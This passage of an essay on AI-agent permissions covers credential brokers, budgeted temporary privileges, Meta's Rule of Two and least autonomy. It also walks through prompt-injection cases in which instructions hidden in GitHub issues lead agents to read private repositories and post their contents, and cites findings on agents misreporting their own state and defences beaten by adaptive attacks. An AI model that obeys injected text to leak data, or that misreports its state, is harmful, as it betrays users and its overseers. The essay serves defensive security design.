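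This weakens the truism behind the case for abolition. Keeping a credential out of an agent's context protects the organisation only if the agent also cannot get someone else to use it. Designers of these systems generally accept this. The goal in *CapSeal* (2026) is that even a malicious agent cannot extract a secret and can trigger only the actions that the broker authorises, but this does not specify how many actions the broker should authorise. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a fully hijacked agent can still use its own grant, although nothing beyond it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes a test in which an agent called a service through a vault without holding a reusable credential. The paper concludes that the remaining risk lies in areas such as least privilege, the authorisation of individual actions and human approval, which the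 original dispute was already about.

A proxy also has to be the agent's only route to the internet. DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model* points out that an agent with general internet access can bring its own token, or fetch one from somewhere else, and bypass the proxy. The security firm Pluto Security examined Managed Agents and praised the vault, but found that the product allowed unrestricted outbound internet access by default. Customers have to choose the limited setting themselves. Some products also protect only some secrets. NVIDIA keeps the key for calling the language model outside the agent's environment, but according to VentureBeat its design places tokens for Slack and other messaging services inside.

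Finally, a proxy gathers many secrets in one place. LiteLLM is a gateway that thousands of companies use to reach language models, and it holds their keys for dozens of AI services. In March 2026 attackers compromised it and collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys. In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman, who teaches at the security training organisation SANS, gives an estimate of 500,000 corporate identities affected and proposes splitting the broker in two. One part decides on requests but has no access to credentials, and the other holds the credentials but acts only on signed decisions from the first. An attacker who broke into only one part could not both approve a request and fulfil it.

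### A permanent identity without permanent permissions

Hartman's design also contains the best reply to the argument from unattended work. Between tasks, the agent has to keep only the identity it shows the issuer, and Surapani and colleagues insist that this identity is separate from permission to act. Authentication establishes which agent is calling, and authorisation establishes whether it may do what it asks. They want authorisation decided afresh for each action.

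In Hartman's example, an agent monitors a company's cloud systems. It has a lasting cryptographic identity, which it must prove again at intervals, but no lasting access to any system. When it needs to read performance data, it asks the broker and receives a token that permits only that and expires after 60 seconds. It needs a separate token for the database. The broker approves low-risk requests automatically, so nobody has to be woken to approve them, and sends riskier ones to a person. An attacker who hijacks the agent just after it receives the first token can read performance data for one minute. Under the traditional set-up, the attacker would have had access to four services at once.

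That comparison is a little generous, because a hijacked agent can keep asking, and the broker would grant it everything in the low-risk category one minute at a time. Hartman's broker does check requests against the agent's normal behaviour and plant fake credentials that raise an alarm when used, so it has some chance of detecting the hijacking.

The benefit of having a broker issue temporary credentials depends on what the agent can reach. Anthropic's incident agent would gain very little, because the broker would automatically approve reading logs and posting on Slack, including the message to the second agent, and the agent would stop working if the broker failed during an incident. The benefit is much larger for an agent that can rewrite firewall rules, because someone who stole a permanent credential could keep rewriting them for months. Many agents need both kinds of access, reading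 logs all day and changing a firewall rule perhaps twice a month, and their owners can treat the two permissions differently.

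## The case for a small permanent baseline with temporary extensions

An owner who treats the two permissions differently must decide which ones the agent keeps and what happens when it needs others. Parkinson and colleagues offer the most detailed answer, elastic least privilege, in which the agent permanently holds a small *baseline* of permissions and can borrow others for a limited time, at a price. So far they have published a design and a short simulation, and they leave building and testing the system to future work.

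An agent that monitors a company's cloud systems might have read access to the logs as its baseline, and get temporary permission to change a firewall rule when it needs to. Two limits apply to these temporary permissions. The agent's owner sets an *envelope*, which lists every permission the issuer may grant without a change of policy. The organisation's security staff set the *ceiling*, which rules out some operations altogether, such as deleting a repository, as well as certain combinations of access that would be acceptable separately.

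The agent holds every permission above the baseline on a temporary lease. Each minute of a lease uses units from the agent's *budget*, an allowance that refills steadily up to a maximum. Returning a permission early stops its deductions. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all leased permissions, leaving only the baseline. If a request is within both limits but the agent has too few units for it, the request goes to the owner, who can approve extra units that the agent can use only for that request.

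Someone who wants to abolish standing privilege could accept most of this. Zero standing privilege forbids only lasting elevated access, so an agent with a harmless baseline already complies. Anthropic's incident agent is roughly an agent with a baseline and no extensions. The dispute would then narrow to what belongs in the baseline.

The new part of the design is that the issuer shows the agent how much each tool would add to its total access, and how much of that total is borrowed but unused. The agent can then compare the access that two possible plans would need.

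### How the issuer sets the price

The cost rate is

ρ = s × Σ(h × w)

where ρ is the number of units the agent pays per minute. The sum, Σ, runs over every permission the agent holds above its baseline.

The weight w measures the power of a permission. Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, which includes changing who may do what. The hardening factor h is 1 for an agent that has made no recent requests and rises with each request, including those the issuer refused. In their example, a request's effect on h halves every 30 minutes.

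The last factor, s, is the stiffness. It multiplies the whole bill as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination:

s = 1/(1 − φ)

Here φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination that the agent already has. The example forbids combining three properties: exposure to untrusted content, access to sensitive data, and a channel for sending data out or changing something. An agent with all three could follow a stranger's instruction to leak the data. With one property, φ is 1/3 and s is 1.5. With two, φ is 2/3 and s is 3. With all three, φ would be 1 and s would be infinite, but the issuer never calculates this because it checks the ceiling first and refuses the request.

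Because s multiplies the price of everything the agent holds, a request that brings the agent closer to the ceiling also raises the price of its existing privileges. The agent pays for what it holds rather than for each request, so it saves nothing by assembling a dangerous combination in small steps.

The properties also remain after the permissions expire. If the agent has read sensitive data, the session counts as having sensitive data until it ends and the system discards the agent's context, because that context may still contain the text.

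### A build fix and an attack

The simulation uses the earlier example of the GitHub assistant. Its user has a public repository, A, contributes to another public repository, D, and owns 48 private ones. The baseline lets the agent read issues on A and D, which already exposes it to untrusted content. The budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. Parkinson and colleagues chose these numbers to make the model's behaviour visible and say the results are not empirical.

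In the first case, the user asks the assistant to fix a failing build in A. Read access to A uses 1.5 units a minute (a weight of 1 times a stiffness of 1.5). Read and write access together use 12, because the combined weight is 4 and being able to write to a public repository raises the stiffness to 3. The assistant borrows only read access at first and finds the fault in six minutes, using 9 units. It then requests write access. The surcharge for a second request brings the rate to about 14 units a minute, and six minutes later the assistant pushes the fix and returns both permissions. The total is 93 units.

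If the assistant had requested both permissions at the start and held them for 20 minutes, the total would have been 240 units. Most of the difference comes from returning the access promptly. Had it requested both at the start but returned them when it finished, after 12 minutes, the total would have been 144. Waiting to request write access reduced the total by only another 51 units, but it also halved the time the assistant could write.

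The researchers scripted the assistant's actions in this case, so the simulation shows that the careful plan is cheaper, but not whether a real agent would choose it.

In the second case, the user asks for a summary of the issues on D, and one issue contains a hidden instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The assistant starts requesting read access to private repositories, one a minute. It now has both untrusted content and sensitive data, so the stiffness is 3, and the surcharge grows with every request. The bill rises from 3.5 units a minute for the first repository to 49.3 for eight.

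Four minutes into the attack, the assistant tries to open a pull request (a proposed code change) on D, where the public could read it. The issuer refuses because this would complete the forbidden combination. The ninth repository would exceed the budget, so the issuer messages the owner. It adds the next 21 requests to the same message, so the owner sees a single request for 22 private repositories during what should be an issue summary. About ten minutes later, the budget runs out and the issuer withdraws all eight repositories. A later attempt to publish also fails because the session still counts as having sensitive data.

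The ceiling stopped the publication, and an issuer with the same ceiling but no prices would also have refused both attempts. The budget only limited how much private code the hijacked assistant could read, and access to eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each still exposes a lot of code. Parkinson and colleagues accept that a budget limits exposure rather than harm. For any access whose misuse can't be undone, they would apply the ceiling or require approval for each use.

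### What the issuer can guarantee

The main guarantee is a bound on borrowed access over time:

∫ e dt ≤ b + r(t₁ − t₀) + Δ

The left side adds up, minute by minute, the total weight e of what the agent holds above its baseline between times t₀ and t₁. This sum cannot exceed the starting budget b, plus refills at rate r, plus any top-ups Δ the owner approves. In the example, an agent that starts the hour with a full budget and gets no top-ups has a limit of 600 + 5 × 60 = 900, enough for write access to five repositories for the whole hour.

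The bound applies whatever the model does, even if it ignores prices. It would also apply to any metered budget, as Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge, so the stiffness, the surcharge and the visible prices add nothing to the guarantee. They can still reduce how much access a budget allows. During the 18-minute attack, the bound alone would have allowed 690 repository-minutes of reading, and the hijacked assistant got 116.

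A budget may not prevent standing privilege, however. With the example's numbers, an agent that renewed its read access to one private repository every hour would use about 3.25 units a minute and get 5 back, so it could keep that access indefinitely. An assistant continuously fixing builds in A would use at least 12 units a minute and run out in under an hour and a half. Different numbers would give different results, but an owner who copied these would interrupt honest work on public code while allowing permanent access to private code.

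The guarantees depend on four assumptions. The baseline must stay within the ceiling. Somebody must have labelled the properties correctly, since a tool with an unnoticed way to send data out would let the agent complete the forbidden combination. Credentials must expire with their leases, and the issuer must be able to revoke them early within a known delay. Every route by which the agent can act must pass through the issuer.

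The last assumption is by far the hardest to satisfy, because a tool server may keep its own token and one agent may ask another for help. If an issuer had been metering Anthropic's incident agent, with Slack in its baseline, it would have counted no additional privilege when that agent got the second agent to write code. An organisation would have to find and close such routes before it could learn much from the bound about what its agents could do.

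### Earlier attempts to price access

People have proposed setting access by an acceptable level of risk since at least 2004, when JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed how the Pentagon protects secrets. The panel argued that trying to minimise risk was a mistake. *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), in Secrecy News, reports that the panel wanted the government to decide how many secret documents it could tolerate losing each year, then share information up to that level of risk. The number had to be above zero because a limit of zero would stop all operations.

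JASON also wanted to judge the risk of each transaction, not just the sensitivity of each document. In the panel's example, reported by The Washington Times (2004), showing someone a document once on a secure screen is less risky than handing over a paper copy. According to Parkinson and colleagues, the panel proposed a risk token equal to one day's on-screen access to one document by an average person with Secret clearance. Riskier access would require more tokens.

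*Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) applies the idea to roles. Each task has a price based on the most damage its misuse could cause, and each employee receives a budget for a fixed period. Employees can perform tasks outside their roles at a multiple of the usual price. In one example, an intern with 200 units a week pays 35 for a task that would cost 7 within the intern's role. Where two duties must stay separate, the multiplier is infinite.

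This limits how much damage an employee can do in any one period. It also gives employees a reason to choose safer methods. A nurse who can send records by encrypted or unencrypted email would use fewer units by choosing the encrypted option. The nurse would want to save units because an employee who runs out early is more likely to face an audit.

The elastic proposal takes the budget, the multipliers and the infinite price from this work, but it charges for holding access over time rather than for each task. This requires an issuer that keeps checking after it grants access. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) had already described this kind of continuing check, contrasting it with classic access control, in which the system checks a request only once. Under usage control, the system can check again while the access is in use and end it if the conditions no longer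 hold. Using a permission can also change the facts on which the next decision depends. Buying an e-book reduces the buyer's balance, just as holding write access drains an agent's budget.

### Will agents respond to prices?

Nobody has shown that a budget will influence agents' choices, and Salim and colleagues had not shown it for people either. They said it was unclear how far a budget would influence employees, and worried that some would avoid necessary work to save units while others would go on a spending spree before their budgets expired. A budget that refills continuously has no deadline, which removes most of the reason for a spree. But an agent also lacks the nurse's motive for saving, because it does not fear an audit. Parkinson and colleagues accept that an agent has no inherent reason to conserve its budget, and that somebody would have to build the incentive into its instructions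 or training.

Current models do not seem to limit their use of access unless prompted. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the models chose the more powerful one in over 30% of cases. The result shows that there is a problem for prices to solve, but not whether they would solve it.

The proposed experiment would compare agents that receive no information about privilege, agents told to prefer less of it, agents that see prices but have no enforced budget, and agents that have both prices and an enforced budget. It would test whether prices alone change agents' choices, which would make the method easy to deploy, or whether only an enforced budget does, in which case prices would have little effect on their own. Agents might also economise too much on privilege and leave their tasks unfinished.

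The nearest existing test uses cumulative limits rather than prices. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues at the AI company Perplexity, 2026) describes a monitor that counts an agent's tool calls, its writes and the amount of text it processes. If a count rises above what was normal in similar past tasks, the monitor holds the next call and prompts the agent to reconsider. It also enforces explicit limits from the user's request, such as a named email recipient or a maximum of three emails. On the hardest of four benchmarks, the complete system cut the success rate of prompt injection attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%, with almost no loss of ordinary work.

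Most of the protection came from the explicit limits. On a second benchmark, AgentDyn, they reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 53.7% to 9.1%, and a list of the tools that similar tasks normally use brought it to 5.9%. The thresholds based on past behaviour lowered it to 1.4%, but agents completed fewer of their tasks under attack, 57.3% instead of 63.6%. When Du and colleagues tested each component separately on part of the hardest benchmark, these thresholds stopped no additional attacks. That fits the simulated attack on the GitHub assistant, where a firm rule prevented the worst outcome and the meter made a smaller difference.

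The two designs also handle persistence in opposite ways. RATION raises its threshold by half each time it interrupts an agent, to avoid interrupting too often, whereas elastic least privilege makes each further request harder. RATION's rule means fewer interruptions for an honest agent on an unusually long task, but also for a hijacked agent that keeps trying.

### Draining the budget

An attacker who cannot steal anything can still use up the budget. Parkinson and colleagues describe this as an attack on availability rather than safety, and point out that running out of budget during an unrelated task is a useful warning. Both points are fair, but the damage could last longer than they suggest, because refused requests count towards the surcharge.

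Suppose the user in the simulation asks for another build fix 20 minutes after the attack emptied the budget. Under the paper's formula, reading and writing A's code would use roughly 70 units a minute instead of 12. The issuer grants a request only if the budget can cover ten minutes at the new rate, which would take about 700 units. The budget holds only 600 when full, so the owner would have to approve an ordinary build fix by hand.

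*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a similar problem in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents that shared one company's tolerance for loss. When a supplier raised its prices, they all bought at once. With only individual spending limits, the agents exceeded the company's tolerance by a factor of 2.4 on average, although every purchase was within its own limit. A shared budget prevented this in all 300 runs, but once the agents had used it up in the rush, routine purchases stopped until it refilled.

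When one group of agents went rogue, another group completed 48% of its work under a single shared budget and 89% when the rogue group had its own smaller budget within the total. The elastic proposal has an agent share its budget with any sub-agents it creates, because it could otherwise multiply its budget by creating more of them. Giving each sub-agent a smaller budget within the shared total would keep that protection and stop one hijacked sub-agent from using up the whole budget.

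### Arbitrary prices

Parkinson and colleagues concede that their weights are arbitrary in absolute terms, but reply that the order matters more than the amounts and that the guarantees hold for any positive weights. This is true, but the guarantees then apply to units rather than harm. If writing to the payroll database and writing to a test repository both have a weight of 3, the issuer will enforce the budget perfectly, but the budget will be a poor measure of how much harm the agent could do.

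In Mohammadi's simulation, when the system charged half the correct price, losses exceeded the company's tolerance in 32% of runs, and this was not visible in the accounts. When it charged four times the correct price, agents could complete only 5% of their proposed purchases by value. Staff would notice overcharging within a day, but might not notice undercharging until the money was gone. Owners who are unsure of the correct price should err on the high side and accept more interruptions.

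Even with perfect prices, somebody has to choose the size of the budget. *Optimal budget allocation in budget-based access control* notes that earlier research focused on how to add budgets to access control and did not address how large they should be.

If an agent can see prices, so can anyone who hijacks it. In the elastic scheme, a repository with a higher price probably holds sensitive data, so an attacker could use the price list to choose targets. Salim and colleagues similarly worried that hospital staff might guess from a high price that a record belonged to somebody famous. Parkinson and colleagues suggest showing only broad price bands, which would reveal less to an attacker but also make it harder for an agent that hasn't been hijacked to compare its options.

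### When repeated requests enlarge the baseline

If an agent borrows the same permission for nearly every task, it may make sense to add that permission to its baseline. The elastic scheme handles this through a slower process that Parkinson and colleagues call plasticity. An audit identifies permissions that the agent has borrowed in at least a set share of its recent tasks and proposes that the owner add them to the baseline. It also proposes removing baseline permissions that the agent has stopped using.

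There is a good argument for letting the baseline grow. Salim and colleagues cite a study of eight Norwegian hospitals where staff could override the access rules when they needed a patient's record. Overrides accounted for 17% of all record accesses, and in one month staff used them on 54% of the active records they opened. Nobody could review that many exceptions, and when an exception becomes routine, checking each one mostly wastes the reviewer's attention.

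But frequent need does not show that permanent access is safe. Suppose the GitHub assistant has borrowed write access to A for 18 of its last 20 tasks, and the owner adds that access to the baseline. The assistant will now also have write access during tasks that don't need it, such as summarising issues that strangers wrote, which was the original problem with the broad token.

The change would also restrict the assistant's other access. Every session would begin with two of the three forbidden properties, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to change a public repository. The issuer would therefore refuse every request to read a private repository, and other borrowing would start at a stiffness of 3 instead of 1.5. An owner who made the change to spare the assistant some requests might not expect it to block access to private code.

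An attacker might create the demand by hiding an instruction in a repository's issues. If the instruction stayed there for weeks, it could make the assistant borrow the same permission in task after task, and the audit would record a recurring need.

Parkinson and colleagues therefore treat recurring use as a reason to start a review, and the owner makes the decision. The review checks the proposed baseline against the ceiling and against a separate policy, which can list permissions an agent may borrow but never keep. Parkinson and colleagues also warn that individually reasonable additions can accumulate into too much access. The budget would not show this, because baseline permissions don't count against it and the bound covers only what the agent borrows. As permissions moved into the baseline, the agent's measured exposure would fall while its permanent access grew back towards the broad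 token the scheme was meant to replace.

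## The objection that single permissions are the wrong thing to limit

A reviewer can find a good reason for each of an agent's permissions and still approve a dangerous agent. Some security researchers therefore think the main problem is what an agent can do by combining several ordinary permissions, rather than whether its access is standing or temporary.

### How an agent published private code

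In July 2026 the security firm Noma Labs demonstrated the problem on Agentic Workflows, which GitHub had launched that year. A team describes a job in plain language, and an AI agent carries it out. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the workflow Noma tested. When somebody assigned an issue, the agent read it and replied with a public comment. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

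On a public repository, the researchers opened an issue that looked like a routine business request but contained an instruction for the agent. The agent fetched a file from a private repository and published its contents in a comment. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub had guardrails against this, but a small change of wording got past them.

Invariant Labs, which also sells security products, had demonstrated a similar leak in 2025 through a different GitHub tool. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* said that everything in that attack worked as designed. Nobody stole a credential, and the agent never exceeded its permissions.

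Defenders of ordinary least privilege can reasonably reply that the agent in the 2026 leak had too much access. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak partly to how the workflow was set up. If the agent needed only the public repository to answer issues, a token limited to that repository would have prevented the leak.

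But suppose the workflow's job is to answer customers' questions using private technical notes. It needs to read the issue, read the notes and post the answer. Least privilege allows all three because the job requires them, and just-in-time access would grant the permissions just as the agent reads the attacker's text. Restricting the token to one private repository would limit what could leak but not prevent the leak.

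### The dangerous trio

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that this kind of theft becomes possible when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The example ceiling in elastic least privilege forbids nearly the same combination.

Outward channels are easy to overlook. A tool that loads an image from a web address can send data out in the address, and so can a link the agent persuades its user to click. A single tool can also provide more than one part of the trio. An email account contains private messages, receives text from strangers and can send replies, so a reviewer who treats "email" as one permission may approve the whole trio.

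Willison lists well over a dozen products in which researchers found such leaks. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outward channel. This fix works when one company controls the whole product, but users now connect tools from several suppliers, and no supplier sees the complete set.

Filtering out malicious instructions does not work reliably, though it would be simpler. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a study in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who could keep adjusting their attempts. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them. Human attackers in a 500-person competition defeated all 12.

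### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trio into a design rule. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

The last property is broader than Willison's outward channel. It also covers an instruction to delete a database, which does damage without sending data out and so fell outside the original trio.

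A team could make the GitHub workflow comply with the rule by letting it answer only issues that employees wrote, by removing its access to private repositories, or by having a person approve each comment. But the first option makes the agent useless to customers, the second may give them worse answers, and the third brings back the delay that the agent was supposed to remove. Meta concedes that the rule will be hard to apply to background work, where human approval is disruptive or ineffective, and that users may approve a warning without reading it.

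Willison liked the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled any two properties together as "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without any access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" was meant to include any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without that property could change things only somewhere like an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's definition answers the objection, but the rule then depends heavily on somebody correctly identifying every system that matters.

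The rule also addresses only attacks that arrive through what the agent reads. A misaligned agent could satisfy the rule by reading only trusted text and still misuse private data and write access, and an honest agent could do the same by mistake. Meta therefore calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute for it.

### Splitting the work between agents

One way to keep the three properties apart is to give them to different agents. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes a design in which a planning agent acts for a user called Alice and passes limited authority to other agents. One of these, DocReader, can only read documents. If a document contains an instruction to push code to production, DocReader may try to follow it, but the system will block the attempt. If the task requires a code change, the planner separately authorises a coding agent, and the system traces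 that authority back to Alice.

This limits what DocReader can do directly. But its job is to report the contents of documents to the planner, and a misleading report could lead the planner to conclude that the task requires a code change. The planner would then authorise the coding agent, the chain of authority would lead back to Alice, and every check would pass. The attacker's instruction would reach production without any agent exceeding its permissions.

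Surapani and colleagues explain why the checks miss this by distinguishing a graph of who passed authority to whom from a graph of where information came from and where it can go. Permissions belong to the first graph, while an injected instruction travels through the second. They compare existing mechanisms with seven requirements for authorising agents and identify limits on accumulated access as one of the two main gaps.

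*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) found in experiments that agents sharing infrastructure often had permission to do more than anyone had asked of them. Enforcement outside the model removed the harm caused by agents exceeding their assigned tasks, but an agent could still misreport its own state while staying within its task. Other agents or people might then act on the false report.

### Predicting who can gain access

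A reviewer of a group of agents would want to know what each might later be able to do, as well as what it can do today. Agents can pass on permissions and create sub-agents, so today's list of permissions may be a poor guide to next week's. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975 that access to a file depends on who can change its access rules. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved that no general method can determine whether a given permission could eventually spread to someone who lacks it.

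They represented a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might access. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program in that row has over the thing in that column. A fixed set of commands can change the table. For example, if Sam owns a file, a command lets Sam add "read" to Joe's cell for that file. Other commands create or delete programs and files. They asked whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that did not previously contain it, and called this question safety.

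Their proof shows that such a table can imitate any computer program. It uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. Each square is represented by a program in the table, and ownership links these programs in order. A right that a program holds over itself represents the symbol on its square, another represents the machine's current state, and each command performs one step of the computation. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another program. A particular right appears in the table if and only if the machine reaches its final state. No procedure can determine for every machine whether that will happen, so no procedure can decide safety for every system.

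The result rules out a single method that works for all systems, but a reviewer may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues gave a method for systems whose commands each make only one change to the table. They admitted that this restriction is unrealistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. If commands cannot create anything new, it is always possible to determine whether a system is safe, but the known methods may take impractically long.

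Safety turned out to be easier to decide in more useful systems. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system in the same year whose safety can be decided in time proportional to its size. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, call it a "myth" that safety is undecidable whenever owners control access to their own files. For one well-known scheme of this kind, they give a method whose running time grows with the cube of the input size, so doubling the input makes the check take about eight times as long. An organisation can therefore choose rules it can analyse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "meta-permissions", which limit what an agent may pass on to others.

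Li and Tripunitara also corrected a suggestion by Harrison and colleagues, who proposed removing trusted users from the table before testing it because otherwise the test would report the obvious fact that an owner can share a file. Li and Tripunitara point out that an untrusted user might still gain access through a trusted one. They keep trusted users in the table and assume only that these users will not start any changes themselves. That assumption is unsafe for an agent that reads strangers' text, because a stranger may persuade the agent to start a change.

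Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove a similar result about agents' behaviour. They imagine an agent that runs one program and, if it ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe requires predicting whether the first program will finish, which is impossible in general. They also conclude that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. The proof requires a tool that can run arbitrary programs, which coding agents have. An agent with a few simple, fixed tools may be much easier to check.

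An organisation can still block an action despite both proofs, because blocking requires no prediction. The 1976 result also concerns only the spread of rights, and no rights spread in Noma's demonstration. The outsider never gained permission to read the private repository, so the table of permissions would have been the same before and after the leak.

### Least autonomy

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) offers a test that a reviewer could run. Least privilege limits what one agent can access, while least autonomy also accounts for what that agent could bring about through other agents it can influence. Parisel avoids the 1976 problem by analysing a fixed set of agents and permissions, then repeating the analysis whenever these change.

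The test begins with the distance between two actions in the organisation's hierarchy:

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole organisation as 0. Each extra level of shared hierarchy divides the distance by four, so two files in one team's folder are close together, while a payroll file and a legal archive may be far apart. F ranges from 1 to 2 and is higher for more sensitive resources.

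Parisel then builds a graph of which agents can influence which others. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can message each other directly. Parisel treats messaging as influence in both directions, since even an agent that only receives tasks sends back results, which may contain an injected instruction. The graph includes a link only if the largest distance between the two agents' relevant actions reaches a threshold that the security team sets.

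A configuration passes if it meets three conditions. No agent's reach, which includes the actions of every agent it can influence, may exceed a set distance. Somebody must have explicitly allowed every link. No linked agents may form a dangerous combination, such as one agent that can both influence another and approve its access.

### One agent approves and another uses

In one of Parisel's examples, an agent in the finance department can write wire transfers and put approvals in a signing queue. A second agent reads that queue and can read engineering's release manifest, which lists what goes into a software release. An approval in the queue unlocks access to the manifest.

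Finance and engineering both belong to Operations, one level below the whole company, so D is 1 and the second factor is 2^−3, or 1/8. The sensitivity multiplier is 1.75, which gives a distance of about 0.219. The security team set the link threshold at exactly this value, so the graph links the first agent to the second.

Both agents are well within the limit of 0.5 on any one agent's reach, so reviewing them separately would reveal no problem. The test still flags the pair because the first agent can both unlock the second agent's access and influence what it does. Anyone who hijacked the first agent might get at the manifest without having permission to read it. The company could fix this by having a person write the approvals instead.

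The test also flags the reverse arrangement, in which the agent that wants access writes the evidence that the approving agent reads.

The test can miss conflicts within a single department. If the manifest is moved into the finance department, the smallest unit that contains both it and the queue is Finance, at depth 2, so the distance falls to about 0.055. This is below the threshold, so the link disappears and the test no longer flags the pair, although one agent can still approve the other's access. Fraud often takes place within one department, as when a clerk requests a payment and a colleague approves it. The security team could lower the threshold to catch such cases, but would then have to review many more links.

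Messaging could also produce too many links. If 50 agents share a chat system and can all message one another, there are 1,225 pairs. If every pair exceeds the threshold, each agent's reach includes everything that any of them can do. The test might have caught the route between Anthropic's two cooperating agents, but it would not have accounted for the human review of their fix.

Parisel says the test screens configurations, so a flag means that somebody should review the arrangement. It does not show that harm has occurred or that anyone could carry out the attack from start to finish. The distances measure separation within the organisation, so reading a file and deleting it are at distance zero. Parisel illustrates the method on an invented company and leaves it to future work to measure how often its flags are right.

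### Least agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, uses the similar-sounding term *least agency* for limiting what each tool may do and how often an agent may use it. For example, a team might restrict the GitHub workflow to one comment per issue and ten files per hour.

Those limits are much easier to apply than Parisel's, because a program can enforce them with a list and a counter, without anyone mapping the whole organisation. They would also stop a hijacked agent from publishing hundreds of files. But Noma's demonstration needed only one private file and one comment, so it would have stayed within both limits, and Parisel's example needs only a single approval. Least agency reduces the damage a dangerous combination can do, while least autonomy is meant to find the combination before anyone uses it.

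### Information outlasts the permission to read it

Short leases protect less against dangerous combinations of permissions than against stolen credentials. Suppose the GitHub assistant gets read access to a private repository at 10:00 and gives it up at 10:05. At 10:30 it gets permission to comment on a public issue. It never holds both permissions at once, so an issuer that checks only current permissions will approve each request. But the private code is still in the assistant's context, and a hidden instruction in the issue could make the assistant paste that code into its comment.

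Harrison and colleagues allowed for this in 1976. In their model, a right counts as leaked even if the same command deletes it immediately after granting it, because a real program would copy data in between. Parisel's test does not represent time, so it gives the same result for a five-minute lease and a permanent permission. Assuming the two are equivalent is often safer for private data.

Expiry works better on the ability to act. Once permission to comment has expired, the assistant can't post anything, whatever it remembers.

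Because an agent keeps what it has read, Meta's rule applies to a whole session rather than each moment. An agent that needs all three properties can start a new session with an empty context or make a one-way switch, such as browsing the internet first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It can still carry a malicious instruction into those systems, but it can't send out what it finds there. If a later lease restored communication in the same session, the attack could continue.

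A lease system can enforce this only if the issuer records what each session has read, as the elastic scheme does, and uses that record to decide what the agent may do next. The record may still not be enough if information leaves the session by another route. For example, the assistant might save a summary of the private code in a shared document before its context disappears, and another agent with permission to post publicly might read the summary the next day, so the issuer would have to track the document too.

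## Can an agent's needs be known before it starts work?

Ceilings, leases and baselines all depend on somebody knowing which permissions a job requires. Critics of one-time configuration argue that nobody can know this for an AI agent at deployment. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that no single fixed set of permissions can achieve least privilege for a general-purpose agent. If so, even a careful owner who configures such an agent only once will get its permissions wrong.

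### The record with people and ordinary software

One-time configuration also fits people and ordinary software badly. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, quoted by Parkinson and colleagues, found that identities in cloud systems used only 1% of the permissions they held. Microsoft publicised the report in March 2023 in a blog post about new features of Entra, its own identity product. Parkinson and colleagues also cite *Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, USENIX Security 2022), which found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed.

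The 1% figure measures use, which is not quite the same as need. Permission to restore a backup may go unused all year and still be necessary.

The 99.8% figure for GitHub is harder to excuse. A workflow is a script that runs the same listed steps, such as testing and building the code, whenever somebody changes a project. Its owner could read the script and work out which permissions it needs, but almost nobody had limited a workflow to those permissions. The figure is therefore evidence of poor configuration rather than of unknowable needs, and some of the excess access that agents hold may also come from carelessness.

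### Why agents might be different

An agent has no fixed script. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and several similar programs. Users extend these agents with "skills", written descriptions of how to achieve a goal. Although a skill looks like a workflow, the model chooses the tools as it goes, so the same skill can produce different tool calls depending on the model, the task and whatever else is in the context.

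Varied work also creates the problem that the GitHub assistant had with its tokens. If an agent's tasks need different permissions, any fixed set will be too broad for some tasks or too narrow for others.

This is also true of a nurse or an accountant, and organisations have tolerated it for decades. It matters more for agents if they hold much more privilege than they need and someone can set it more accurately by looking at each task.

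### What an agent uses and what it needs

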